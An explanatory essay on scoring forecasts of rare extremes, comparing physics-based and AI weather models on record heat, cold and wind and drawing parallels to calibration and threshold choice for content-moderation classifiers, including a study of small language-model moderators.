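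Developers usually avoid this by collecting events separately, and Ferro and Stephenson explain when that is legitimate. The hit rate depends only on cases where the event occurred, just as a medical test detects a fixed share of patients with a disease however many people have it. An evaluator may therefore add as many events as are available, provided they resemble those that will occur in use. A sample of only winter rain would misrepresent a model's skill over the whole year. Similarly, harmful requests that employees wrote for testing might misrepresent how well a safety classifier detects real ones.

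Ferro offers another way around the shortage, which is to learn about very rare events from moderately rare ones. The method assumes that, below some base rate, the share of cases that are hits follows

a/n = κ p^(1/η),

where the two constants, κ and η, describe the forecasting system. The evaluator estimates them from all the cases beyond a moderate threshold and then calculates the hit rate for a more extreme one. A lower threshold provides more data but makes the formula less accurate. The method also assumes that the system behaves the same way further out, which is exactly what researchers dispute about AI weather models. If the deterministic models did have a soft cap near the highest values in their training data, their results on moderate heat would make them look too good on record heat.

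Haiden (2014), in *Verification of extreme events in numerical weather prediction*, suggests using SEDI for events that happen once or twice a year and studying the most extreme ones case by case. The most extreme events would then have no single summary score, which seems right when there are only a handful of them.

### When wrong labels outnumber the events

So far, the observed outcomes have counted as correct. Suppose instead that 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful, a base rate of 0.1%, and that the people who label them make a mistake 0.5% of the time, whether the request is harmful or not. On average, the labels come out like this:

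| | Labeled harmful | Labeled harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Truly harmful (100)** | 99.5 | 0.5 |
| **Truly harmless (99,900)** | 499.5 | 99,400.5 |

The labelers are 99.5% accurate, but only 17% of the requests they label harmful actually are. Measured against their labels, a classifier that flagged exactly the 100 harmful requests would have a hit rate of 17% and an F1 of 0.28. It would be 99.5% correct, compared with 99.4% for a classifier that never flagged anything.

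Label errors can also rank a worse system above a better one. Suppose a second classifier flags the same 100 requests plus 200 harmless ones that the labelers wrongly marked as harmful. It is worse because it raises 200 false alarms, but its measured F1 is higher, at 0.67. This could easily happen if the second classifier learned from labels with the same kinds of mistakes.

For nine in ten "harmful" labels to be right, labelers could mislabel no more than 1 in 9,000 harmless requests. It takes less work to have someone else check the 599 requests labeled harmful. If the second reviewer is as accurate as the first labelers and makes unrelated mistakes, only two or three of the 499.5 wrong labels remain. The check removes far fewer if the reviewer and the first labelers find the same requests ambiguous, as people who grade AI answers often do. It also can't find harmful requests that the first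 labelers marked harmless. If they had overlooked 20 of the 100 harmful requests, those 20 would be scattered among more than 99,000 others.

### Two versions of the same record

In weather forecasting, the labels come from one of several possible reconstructions of the weather. Van Velthoven and colleagues took the old records from ERA5 and counted how often the weather of 2020 exceeded them, both in ERA5 and in ECMWF's own analysis, which HRES starts from.

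ERA5 had 7,754 cases of record heat and ECMWF's analysis had 4,102, but only 2,548 were in both. Treating one data set as a forecast of the other gives an F1 of 0.43 for heat and 0.49 for both cold and wind. The table shows the F1 of the two-day forecasts against each data set's events.

| Model | Heat, ERA5 | Heat, ECMWF analysis | Wind, ERA5 | Wind, ECMWF analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 0.290 | **0.533** | 0.320 | **0.465** |
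| GraphCast | 0.466 | 0.398 | 0.323 | 0.219 |
| Pangu-Weather | 0.481 | 0.393 | 0.300 | 0.201 |
| Fuxi | **0.484** | 0.376 | **0.362** | 0.223 |

On heat, HRES has the worst F1 when scored against ERA5 and the best when scored against ECMWF's analysis. It forecast 5,489 heat records, 29% fewer than in ERA5 and 34% more than in ECMWF's analysis. On wind, HRES also has the best F1 only against ECMWF's analysis.

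Two-day forecasts from all three AI models matched ERA5's heat records better than ECMWF's analysis of the forecast day did. Small differences mean little here, because the forecast scores weight cases by area and the comparison between data sets doesn't. The AI models were trained on ERA5, and HRES shares a forecasting system with ECMWF's analysis. Part of each score therefore reflects how closely a model is related to the data set used for the labels, as with the classifier that reproduced its labelers' mistakes.

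A difference of a few tenths of a degree between data sets hardly affects an average error, but it can decide whether a day breaks a record. ERA5, which comes from an older version of ECMWF's system with a coarser grid, tends to have higher monthly maximum temperatures over tropical land than ECMWF's analysis. The two data sets disagreed even more on wind records that beat the previous record by more than two standard deviations of the local yearly extremes. ERA5 had 112 of these and ECMWF's analysis had 467.

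ECMWF's analysis may also mislabel some events as records. The old records come from ERA5, so a "record" in the analysis may only mean that the analysis runs warmer or windier than ERA5 in that place. Biegert and colleagues reduced the mismatch between models by testing versions of the AI models that start from the same ECMWF analysis as HRES, and scoring all of them against it. This makes the comparison fairer but can't show whether the analysis is right. Van Velthoven and colleagues recommend station measurements as an independent check, which would help where there are enough stations.

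## Scoring only the events that happened, and weighting by threshold

Even when everyone agrees on which cases were events, thousands of quiet cases can outweigh them in an average score. One fix is to average the error over the events alone, as Zhang and colleagues did for weather records. But this rewards forecasters who always predict disaster, and the main corrections favor cautious forecasts or ignore how large the forecasts were.

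### The forecaster's dilemma

The flood service described earlier faces a 20% chance of 50 mm of rain and an 80% chance of 5 mm. If an evaluator scores only the days with heavy rain, a forecast of 50 mm every day gets a perfect score, while a forecast of the true mean, 14 mm, has a squared error of 1,296. The constant 50 mm forecast would still score perfectly if the chance of heavy rain were 2%, because the dry days are never scored. Under this scoring, the best forecast is the mean rainfall given that the event happens, however unlikely the event is.

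Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues named the problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) and simulated it with 10,000 outcomes from a standard normal distribution. Only a third of the variance is predictable. The "perfect" forecaster knows the predictable part of each outcome and forecasts the resulting mean. The "unconditional" forecaster always forecasts 0, and the "extremist" adds 2.5 to every perfect forecast.

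| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all cases | Mean squared error, top 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| **Perfect** | **0.67** | 2.12 |
| **Unconditional** | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| **Extremist** | 6.96 | **1.61** |

Outcomes in the top 5% average about 2.1. The perfect forecasts for those cases average only about 0.7, because most of what made the outcomes high was unpredictable. The extremist's forecasts average about 3.2, which is closer to the actual outcomes. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes the same effect in a shop. If a manager checks the sales forecasts only when strawberries have sold out by midday, the forecasts will look too low even if they are well calibrated.

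Lerch and colleagues found that the extremist loses its advantage when outcomes are easier to predict. In their setup, adding 2.5 improves the squared error on the top 5% only if more than about 61% of the variance is unpredictable. But even when only 10% of the variance is unpredictable, adding any amount up to about 0.4 would improve the score.

People often publicly judge forecasters only on the events that happened. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009, an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. Lerch and colleagues write that if people examine forecasts only after catastrophes, "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy". Similarly, a filter that blocks everything gets a perfect score on a safety test made up only of harmful prompts.

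Giving events extra weight while keeping the other cases has a milder form of the same fault. If each day of heavy rain counts ten times, a forecaster who believes the chance of heavy rain is 20% gets the best expected Brier score by stating 71%. Under squared error, the best single rainfall forecast rises from 14 mm to 37 mm. Lerch and colleagues cite a general proof that a proper score stops being proper when an evaluator multiplies it by a weight that varies with the outcome.

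### Selecting cases by the forecast

An evaluator could instead select cases in which the forecast was extreme. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (Taggart, 2021) shows how competitors could exploit several versions of this approach. In one example, a weather agency has a cheap automated system, A, and a more expensive one, B, whose staff see A's forecast before issuing their own. The agency will keep B only if its squared error is lower than A's in hours with heavy rain.

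| The agency scores only hours when | How a competitor can exploit this |
|---|---|
| at least 20 mm fell | B forecasts the mean rainfall given that at least 20 mm falls |
| A or B forecast at least 20 mm | B raises a forecast to 20 mm when it expects that to beat A |
| A or B forecast at least 20 mm, or that much fell | B does the same, and otherwise forecasts 19.9 mm |
| A forecast at least 20 mm | A never forecasts more than 19.9 mm, so there is no comparison |

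Suppose A forecasts 2 mm and B's staff expect 15 mm. The agency would ignore the hour if B forecast 15 mm, but would include it in the comparison if B forecast 20 mm. B would then expect its own error to be about 5 mm and A's to be about 13 mm.

Lerch and colleagues point out that selecting cases by the forecast is still a sound way to check one system's calibration, since 20 mm forecasts should be followed by 20 mm of rain on average. The preprint of *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) added a test on cases where the forecast itself broke the old record, and HRES again did better than the AI models. This partly answers the objection to scoring only the records that occurred, although each model's own forecasts then determine which cases count.

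The choice of cases matters even if the developers of these models weren't gaming the test. HRES predicts records more often than the AI models do, so it benefits from any score that leaves out false alarms.

### Squared error above a threshold

Taggart's solution keeps every case but divides the squared error into two parts, one for values below a threshold and one for values above it. Let u be the forecast minus the threshold and v the outcome minus the threshold. The upper part is

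[v]² − [u]² − 2(v − u)[u],

where square brackets replace a negative number with zero. The penalty takes a simpler form in each cell of the yes-or-no table:

| | Penalty |
|---|---|
| **Hit** | (u − v)² |
| **Miss** | v² |
| **False alarm** | u² − 2uv |
| **Correct negative** | 0 |

In a false alarm, v is zero or negative, so the term −2uv never reduces the penalty. The upper and lower parts add up to the ordinary squared error. Both are consistent for the mean, so forecasters can't improve their expected score by exaggerating.

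Dividing the score at a threshold can reveal differences that the overall average hides. Taggart simulated 10,000 forecasts from two systems, one with smaller errors below a value of 10 and the other with smaller errors above it. Their overall mean squared errors were 4.14 and 4.02, too close to separate statistically. Below the threshold, the first system scored 0.61 and the second 2.65. Above it, they scored 3.53 and 1.36. The second system is clearly better for someone who acts only on high values.

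### Why a false alarm costs three times as much as a miss

Suppose a city opens cooling centers at 40°C. If the forecast is 39°C and the day reaches 41°C, the upper part of the score gives the miss a penalty of 1 point. If the forecast is 41°C and the day reaches 39°C, it gives the false alarm a penalty of 3 points. In general, when the forecast and the outcome are on opposite sides of the threshold, each a distance k from it, the penalty is k² for a miss and 3k² for a false alarm.

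Taggart's interpretation of the score explains where the 3 comes from. In it, many investors are each offered an asset at a different price, and they buy if the forecast value is above their price. An investor who makes the wrong choice loses the difference between the price and the true value. Adding up these losses over every price between the forecast and the outcome, then doubling the total, gives the ordinary squared error. The upper part of the score includes only prices above the threshold.

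In both mirrored cases, the relevant prices run from the threshold to k above it. After a miss, the true value is at the top of that range, so the average loss is k/2. After a false alarm, the true value is k below the threshold, so the average loss is 3k/2. Multiplying each average by the width of the range, k, and doubling gives k² for the miss and 3k² for the false alarm. The lower part of the score gives 3k² for the miss and k² for the false alarm, so the ordinary squared error is 4k² for both mistakes.

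The ratio is 3 to 1 only when the distances are equal. A forecast of 41°C on a day that reaches 30°C gets a penalty of 21 points, while a forecast of 30°C on a day that reaches 41°C gets a penalty of 1 point. Biegert and colleagues, who derive the 3-to-1 ratio in their comparison of weather models, warn against reading it as an economic cost ratio. Few cities would consider opening an unnecessary cooling center three times as bad as going through a heat wave without one.

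The score can even penalize a correct warning more than a miss. If the day reaches 41°C, a forecast of 43°C receives a penalty of 4 points, while a forecast of 39°C, which would have kept the centers closed, receives a penalty of 1.

The threshold-weighted score removes the reward for always predicting disaster, but it still pulls forecasts toward the mean, which is a poor basis for warnings. With a threshold of 25 mm, the flood service's expected penalty is 125 for any forecast up to 25 mm and 1,300 for a forecast of 50 mm, so the service still scores best by never forecasting enough rain for a warning.

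Taggart's method also works for other quantities, and using one of them could avoid this problem. The flood service could ask for the 90th percentile of rainfall, which is 50 mm on these days, so it would always warn. The matching threshold-weighted score penalizes a miss nine times as heavily as a false alarm at the same distance from the threshold. The choice of quantity can also change which system looks better. In tests on heavy rain in Sydney, one of two systems run by Australia's Bureau of Meteorology had better one-day forecasts of the 90th percentile, while the other did better on the 25th.

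### Weighting probability forecasts

For forecasts that give a full range of probabilities, the usual score is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. It adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold ("will it exceed 20 mm?", "will it exceed 21 mm?"). A threshold-weighted CRPS adds up only the scores for thresholds that matter to the user, such as those above 25 mm. This version remains proper because the evaluator chooses the thresholds without looking at the outcome.

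In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, weighting the CRPS by threshold restores the correct order for high outcomes. The perfect forecaster scores 0.018, the unconditional forecaster 0.019 and the extremist 0.575. But the first two scores are very close, even though the perfect forecaster knows everything that can be known in advance and the unconditional forecaster knows nothing about individual cases. With the ordinary CRPS, these two score 0.46 and 0.57.

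Telling two good forecasters apart may therefore take more data with a weighted score. Lerch and colleagues compared a correct normal distribution with an incorrect one with heavier tails, using samples with about five expected outcomes in the tail of interest. For extreme thresholds, an unweighted score based on the logarithm of the forecast probability detected the difference much better than the weighted scores, because it uses evidence from the whole distribution while they use mostly the tail. A user who cares only about the tail may still prefer a weighted score, since a forecast can be better overall but worse in the tail.

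### The potential CRPS

Someone has to turn a deterministic forecast into probabilities before using the CRPS. Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*, proposed doing this in the same way for AI and physics-based models and called the result the potential CRPS. Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, added the threshold weighting. The procedure has three steps:

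1. For one model, place and lead time, collect all the forecasts in the test period and the outcomes that followed.
2. Replace each forecast with a probability distribution over those outcomes. A higher forecast can never lead to a distribution that favors lower values. Among all the distributions that obey this rule, use those with the best average CRPS.
3. Score the new distributions, counting only thresholds beyond the chosen extreme.

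For a fixed threshold, only the order of the original forecasts matters. If an AI model shrinks every departure from average to 60% of its proper size, recalibration undoes the shrinkage completely. This is fair if the goal is to measure how much information the forecasts contain. But a city that opens cooling centers when the raw forecast reaches 40°C would get too few warnings, and the potential CRPS would not show it.

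Biegert and colleagues argue that forecasters can use this hidden information. Someone who knows that a model's forecasts of 37°C have often preceded 41°C can issue a warning at 37°C. This requires enough past cases, and a new record has none by definition. If the evaluator fits the new distributions to the historical archive, they give a new record zero probability, because they include only outcomes already in the data. Every model then gets the same score, the amount by which the outcome beat the previous record.

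The published scores avoid this because the evaluator fits and scores the distributions on the same test data, which include the new records, so the results are optimistic. Suppose a place had one record in the year, and the model's highest forecast relative to the old record came at the same time. The recalibrated forecast for that case would be exactly right, even if the original was 10 degrees too low.

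With this method, the AI models did well on forecasts for 2020. GraphCast beat HRES on every variable, type of monthly record and lead time. Biegert and colleagues tried recalibration on new data, with distributions fitted to 2018 and 2019. The ranking of Pangu-Weather and HRES, the two models in that test, mostly held for the most extreme 1% of values. The gap between potential and achieved scores generally widened at more extreme thresholds.

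### One set of forecasts, several rankings

The 2020 results seem to contradict those of Zhang and colleagues. To find out why, Biegert and Zhang worked together on the test for 2022, along with Sam Allen and Sebastian Lerch. Biegert and colleagues compared HRES with the AI models Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Aurora, using forecasts from 708 start times for 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10 days ahead. They used Zhang and colleagues' definition of heat, cold and wind records, again over land. All four models started from the same ECMWF analysis and faced the same outcomes, so the scores account for the differences between these rankings:

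| Score | Result |
|---|---|
| **Squared error, all cases** | HRES slightly ahead at one day; Aurora best for temperature after that |
| **Squared error, records only** | HRES generally best for heat, cold and wind; Pangu-Weather generally worst |
| **Threshold-weighted potential CRPS** | HRES best at short lead times; Aurora and GraphCast ahead for cold at medium and long ones |
| **Threshold-weighted squared error** | Aurora generally best; HRES worst at longer lead times |

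The counts of hits, misses and false alarms explain the reversal. The next table shows these counts for heat records, with all lead times combined. The last three columns show how much of each model's threshold-weighted squared error came from each type of case.

| Model | Miss rate | False alarm ratio | Frequency bias | Share from hits | Share from misses | Share from false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
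| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 | 8% | 7% | 86% |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 | 9% | 60% | 31% |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 | 13% | 28% | 59% |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 | 22% | 58% | 19% |

For every 100 heat records, HRES caught 53 and raised 99 false alarms, while Aurora caught 27 and raised 11. A score limited to the records that occurred leaves out all 99 of HRES's false alarms, which account for 86% of its penalty under the threshold-weighted squared error. Judging by the counts and shares, an average HRES false alarm added about six times as much to the penalty as an average HRES miss. For Aurora, the ratio was about two.

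HRES predicted too many heat records, but overprediction only partly explains its false alarms. It predicted almost as many wind records as occurred, with a frequency bias of 0.99, yet false alarms made up 77% of its penalty because many of the predictions were for the wrong place or time. Aurora predicted only 15 wind records for every 100 that occurred, yet it generally had the best threshold-weighted squared error, so that score is a poor basis for choosing a model for storm warnings.

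Biegert and colleagues conclude that HRES's advantage on records appears specific to the score that ignores false alarms. That seems too strong given their own counts. The threat score penalizes misses and false alarms equally, and by that measure HRES leads Aurora for heat (0.27 to 0.24), cold (0.36 to 0.32) and wind (0.23 to 0.09). Pangu-Weather and GraphCast score lower than Aurora on all three. HRES therefore performed better for someone who considers the two mistakes equally bad, though only slightly better for temperature.

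The four models differed much less in discrimination than in calibration, which accounted for most of the difference in their threshold-weighted squared error. Pangu-Weather consistently discriminated least well, and HRES became much less well calibrated at longer lead times. The differences in calibration partly reflect the definition used here, which counts a forecast as calibrated if it equals the average outcome that follows it. That standard suits models trained on squared error better than it suits HRES.

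The AI models' forecasts contain roughly as much information about extremes as those of HRES, but someone who uses the forecast values without adjusting them will miss many more record-breaking events with the AI models. Lowering the warning level for an AI model could catch some of these events, but it would also cause more false alarms.

The results also depend on the region. Over the whole globe, including the oceans, HRES's frequency bias for heat records falls from 1.52 to 0.36, and its miss rate rises to 84%. Aurora then has the lower squared error on heat records at every lead time, even when the score excludes false alarms.

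Biegert and colleagues list other limits. They tested only one year and one physics-based model, and using ECMWF's analysis as the outcome slightly favors HRES. They calculated confidence intervals as if errors at different times and places were independent, which probably makes the intervals too narrow. They also accept that the threshold-weighted squared error arguably favors AI models trained on squared error and may not suit users who fear misses more than false alarms. They consider it an open question whether any score can fairly evaluate deterministic forecasts of extremes.

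### What no scoring function can assess

Scoring functions cannot properly assess some properties of extremes, such as the highest value that could ever occur or the index that describes how quickly the probabilities of extreme values fall. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) proved in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that no scoring function for such a quantity always gives the true value the uniquely best expected score.

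The reason is easiest to see with the highest possible temperature. Suppose one weather pattern can produce at most 45°C and another at most 50°C. If the hotter pattern has any chance of occurring, even one in a billion, the highest possible temperature is 50°C. But an expected score is an average, so it changes gradually as that chance changes. A score that correctly favors "45" when the hotter pattern is impossible and "50" when it is certain must rate the two answers equally at some chance in between, even though 50 is still the correct answer there.

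Asking for the whole probability distribution doesn't solve the problem. Brehmer and Strokorb show that two distributions can have almost the same expected score under any proper scoring rule while differing greatly in their tails. If a forecast that is exactly right is mixed with a one-in-a-million chance of a distribution with far more extreme values, its expected score worsens by roughly a millionth of a fixed amount, which no realistic test set would reveal. This applies to the threshold-weighted CRPS too.

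Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024) strengthen the result in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* and see no benefit in using proper scores to decide whether a forecast has the right kind of tail. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which evaluates machine-learning predictions with proper scores, also cautions in its limitations that two models can have similar expected scores but different tails.

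Despite these results, evaluators can score some forecasts of extremes. They can use a proper score for the probability of passing 45°C and a consistent score for a high percentile, such as the temperature that one summer in a hundred will exceed, but no such score works for the temperature that no summer will ever exceed. Brehmer and Strokorb warn that even where a suitable score exists, realistic samples may be too small to distinguish between competing forecasts.

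## Reliability diagrams and calibration where the decision is made

AI and physics-based weather models differed more in calibration, the agreement between forecasts and what then happens, than in how well they separated extremes from ordinary weather. Calibration is easiest to check when the forecasts are probabilities. If a filter gives a request a 95% chance of being harmful, a company may block it without asking anyone, so it matters whether 95% of such requests really are harmful. But most calibration figures are averages over every case, so they can hide errors in the few cases that lead to action.

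### Building a reliability diagram

Suppose a weather service has issued 1,000 storm forecasts, using only the probabilities 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. A reliability diagram shows how often a storm followed the forecasts at each stated probability.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Storms | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 | 48 | 8% |
| 30% | 200 | 50 | 25% |
| 50% | 100 | 42 | 42% |
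| 70% | 60 | 36 | 60% |
| 90% | 40 | 30 | 75% |

A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency against the stated probability. The points for a perfectly calibrated forecaster lie on the diagonal. Here all the points lie below it, and the gap grows from 2 percentage points to 15, so this service overstates the chance of a storm most when its stated probability is highest. The Met Office's *Reliability and sharpness diagrams* gives a similar example, in which events with a stated probability of 65% happened about 55% of the time. It notes that readers can use the diagram to correct the forecasts, which here would mean reading "90%" as 75%.

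The diagram should also show the number of forecasts in each group, usually as a small bar chart. With 40 forecasts at 90%, the 95% interval for the true frequency runs from 60% to 86%, so the overstatement is probably real. Three storms in only four forecasts would be very little evidence of it. ECMWF's *Using Verification Metrics alongside the Forecast* warns forecasters against drawing confident conclusions about probability ranges with so few forecasts.

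The counts also show how often the forecasts depart from the base rate, which meteorologists call sharpness. The Met Office says that forecasts offer planners little beyond the climate record if nearly all of them are close to the base rate.

### Three parts of the Brier score

In 1973 Allan Murphy, who later wrote the history of Finley's forecasts, split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

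- **Miscalibration** is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency in the same group.
- **Discrimination** is the average squared gap between each group's observed frequency and the base rate. A higher value is better, which is why the formula subtracts it.
- **Uncertainty** is p(1 − p), where p is the base rate. It is the same for every forecaster facing the same cases.

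Siegert (2017), in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, derives the split more simply by comparing three sets of forecasts. Miscalibration is the improvement in the Brier score from replacing each stated probability with the observed frequency in its group. Discrimination is how much these corrected forecasts improve on a constant forecast of the base rate, and uncertainty is the score of that constant forecast.

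The table below applies the split to Finley's tornado forecasts. The first row treats his "tornado" as 100% and his "no tornado" as 0%. The second row instead uses how often a tornado followed each forecast.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Finley, 100% or 0%** | 0.0339 | 0.0186 | 0.0025 | 0.0179 |
| **Finley, 28% or 0.9%** | 0.0153 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0179 |
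| **Always 1.8%** | 0.0179 | 0 | 0 | 0.0179 |

Finley's yes-or-no forecasts score worse than the constant forecast only because they are miscalibrated. Relabeling them removes the miscalibration and leaves discrimination at 0.0025, which is 14.2% of the 0.0179 that a perfect forecaster would reach. That share equals Doolittle's product, the 1884 score that multiplies two measures of skill.

The forecaster who always says 1.8% is perfectly calibrated, because tornadoes occur in 1.8% of cases. But the forecast is useless for deciding when to warn, because it is the same every time. Anyone relying on it would always warn or never warn, depending on their threshold. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, caution that judging forecasters by calibration can penalize useful forecasting. Judging by calibration would rank this constant forecast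 above any informative forecaster whose probabilities were slightly off.

### How one number hides the flagged cases

Machine-learning researchers usually summarize a reliability diagram by its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency, with each group weighted by its number of cases. The storm forecasts have an ECE of 0.042.

The weighting causes the same trouble as in other averages. Suppose a filter scores 10,000 requests.

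| Stated probability | Requests | Harmful | Observed frequency | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,900 | 99 | 1% | 0 |
| 95% | 100 | 60 | 60% | 0.0035 |

If a company suspends an account whenever the filter's stated probability exceeds 90%, 40 of its 100 suspensions are wrong. The filter's probabilities implied only five mistakes, and its ECE of 0.0035 looks excellent. A second filter that stated 60% for those 100 requests and 1.5% for the rest would have a worse ECE, 0.005, although its probabilities would be off only by half a percentage point, on requests that nobody acts on.

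Whether the first filter's error matters depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 50%, both 95% and 60% lead to the same action, so correcting the probability would not change what is done. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) makes the general point that a classifier calibrated only at the decision threshold can support good yes-or-no decisions, even if it is very unreliable elsewhere. Its decisions would no longer be good if someone moved the threshold because the costs or the base rate had changed.

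*Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025) proposes cutoff calibration error, which measures the largest error over any range of stated probabilities, including all those above the threshold. This is closer to what a decision-maker needs, but it still weights the error by the share of cases in the range and cannot exceed the ECE, so the filter would again score 0.0035. Reporting the flagged cases alone is more informative. The 100 flags had an average stated probability of 95% and an observed frequency of 60%.

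*When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail* (2026) found almost no correlation across 45 classification tasks between a model's ECE and the improvement in F1 from tuning its threshold, so ECE was a poor guide to which thresholds needed adjusting. Neural networks had by far the largest average ECE, 0.086 against 0.012 to 0.027 for the other kinds of model, but gained least from tuning. The weak correlation is not very surprising, because the best threshold for F1 is half the F1 achieved at that threshold, and so even a perfectly calibrated model can gain by moving away from 50%.

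### Choosing the groups

Most systems produce many different probabilities, so evaluators sort them into ranges, or bins. Errors within a bin can cancel out. If 500 forecasts of 92% come true 99% of the time and 500 forecasts of 98% come true 91% of the time, a single bin from 90% to 100% has an average forecast of 95% and an observed rate of 95%, so it shows no error. Splitting the bin at 95% gives an ECE of 0.07.

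A reliability diagram can also change because of an arbitrary choice of bins. In *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021) plotted the same daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, using 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins, and the three diagrams looked drastically different. Putting equal numbers of forecasts in each bin did not reliably solve the problem. Siegert also notes that the three parts of the Brier score no longer add up exactly to the full score when evaluators calculate them from bin averages, because averaging in effect replaces the original forecasts with different ones.

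*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that ECE also tends to fall as the test set grows, even if the model's calibration stays the same. This happens because chance differences in bins with few examples look like miscalibration, so comparing ECEs from test sets of different sizes can mislead.

Without bins, ECE can change sharply when forecasts change only slightly, as *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error* (2025) explains. For example, if half the cases are events and a forecaster says 50.1% before every event and 49.9% before every non-event, the exact ECE is 0.499, close to the worst possible for forecasts near 50%. Moving every forecast by a tenth of a percentage point, to 50%, would reduce the ECE to zero but destroy the forecaster's perfect discrimination between events and non-events.

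Dimitriadis and colleagues let the data choose the groups, using a method called isotonic regression. It assumes that a higher stated probability never means a lower real chance. Take six forecasts in order, with 1 for rain and 0 for no rain:

| Stated probability | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Outcome** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Estimated frequency** | 0% | 33% | 33% | 33% | 100% | 100% |

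The outcomes fall from 1 to 0 between the 20% and 30% forecasts, which breaks the assumption. The method therefore pools those two and gives both a frequency of 50%. The next outcome is 0, lower than 50%, so it joins the group and the frequency becomes 33%. The method continues until the frequencies no longer fall anywhere as the forecasts rise. Nobody has to choose the number of bins, so two analysts with the same data get the same diagram.

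In simulations, isotonic regression estimated the true frequencies more accurately than ordinary binning in almost every setting. The exception was when the true frequency hardly changed with the forecast, where using very few bins did slightly better. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) notes that researchers had long used isotonic regression to recalibrate classifiers, but only recently to draw reliability diagrams. The method's main assumption, that answers given with higher confidence are right at least as often, can fail. If a model's 90% answers are right less often than its 80% answers, isotonic regression merges the two groups, and *Classifier Calibration* (2021) describes the resulting correction as suboptimal.

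### What recalibration can and cannot mend

In a short guide to the Brier score, Zhu and Ebert write that forecasters can in principle always correct miscalibration statistically, but cannot improve discrimination this way. The Niamey forecasts illustrate this. The last column below shows each forecast's Brier score minus its miscalibration.

| Rain forecast | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score if recalibrated |
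|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF ensemble | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.200 |
| ECMWF ensemble, statistically corrected | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.214 |
| Past climate | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.212 |
| Statistical model | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.189 |

The ECMWF ensemble scored worse than a forecast that always stated the base rate, which would have scored 0.244 with no information about individual days. After recalibration, the ensemble would have been second best. The recalibration used isotonic regression, which changed all the ensemble's forecasts from 40% to 81% to a 48% chance of rain. The corrected scores are optimistic because the method uses the same 92 days to fit the correction and to score it.

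Moving the threshold can have the same effect as recalibrating. In the storm example, a school that wants to close when the real chance is at least 60% can relabel the 70% forecasts as 60%, or leave them alone and close at a stated 70%. It closes on the same days either way. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) proves that either approach removes all the loss due to miscalibration, as long as the observed frequency never falls as the stated probability rises.

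It also describes a fault that neither approach can fix. Suppose that half of the 100 requests the filter rated at 95% came from new accounts and half from old accounts, and that 90% of the requests from new accounts were harmful, compared with 30% of those from old accounts. Recalibrating to 60% would be right on average but wrong for both groups. No threshold could separate the groups because every request has the same rating, so the filter would need to use the age of the account.

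Recalibration also needs enough past cases, and the most important group often has the fewest. If 6 of 10 flagged requests were harmful, the 95% confidence interval for the true frequency runs from 31% to 83%.

### Content moderators

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) measured calibration separately from two other qualities of AI content moderators: which kind of mistake they make, and whether their confidence identifies their mistakes. Six general-purpose language models decided whether to flag each of about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks, roughly half of them harmful. All six were fairly small, openly downloadable models well behind today's best, so the results are more useful for learning how to evaluate a moderator than for judging what current ones can do.

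Hu measured each model's confidence by the probability it assigned to its chosen answer. The six models averaged 94% confidence and 74% accuracy. The last two columns show each model's error rate on all items and on the half it was most confident about. Those are the items that would go unreviewed if people checked only the other half.

| Model | False alarm rate | Miss rate | ECE | Errors, all items | Errors, most confident half |
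|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19% | 9% | 0.126 | 13.6% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27% | 8% | 0.168 | 17.3% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 26% | 0.195 | 20.5% | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 10% | 0.197 | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% | 0.127 | 32.2% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% | 0.368 | 46.4% | 33.2% |

OLMo and Qwen2.5-32B have nearly the same ECE, but OLMo misses six times as many harmful items. OLMo's confidence is also a poor guide to its mistakes. If reviewers never erred, checking the less confident half of each model's answers would correct 84% of Qwen2.5-32B's errors and 62% of OLMo's, while checking a random half would correct 50%. Since OLMo makes more than five misses for each false alarm, most of its remaining errors are probably harmful items that it confidently let through.

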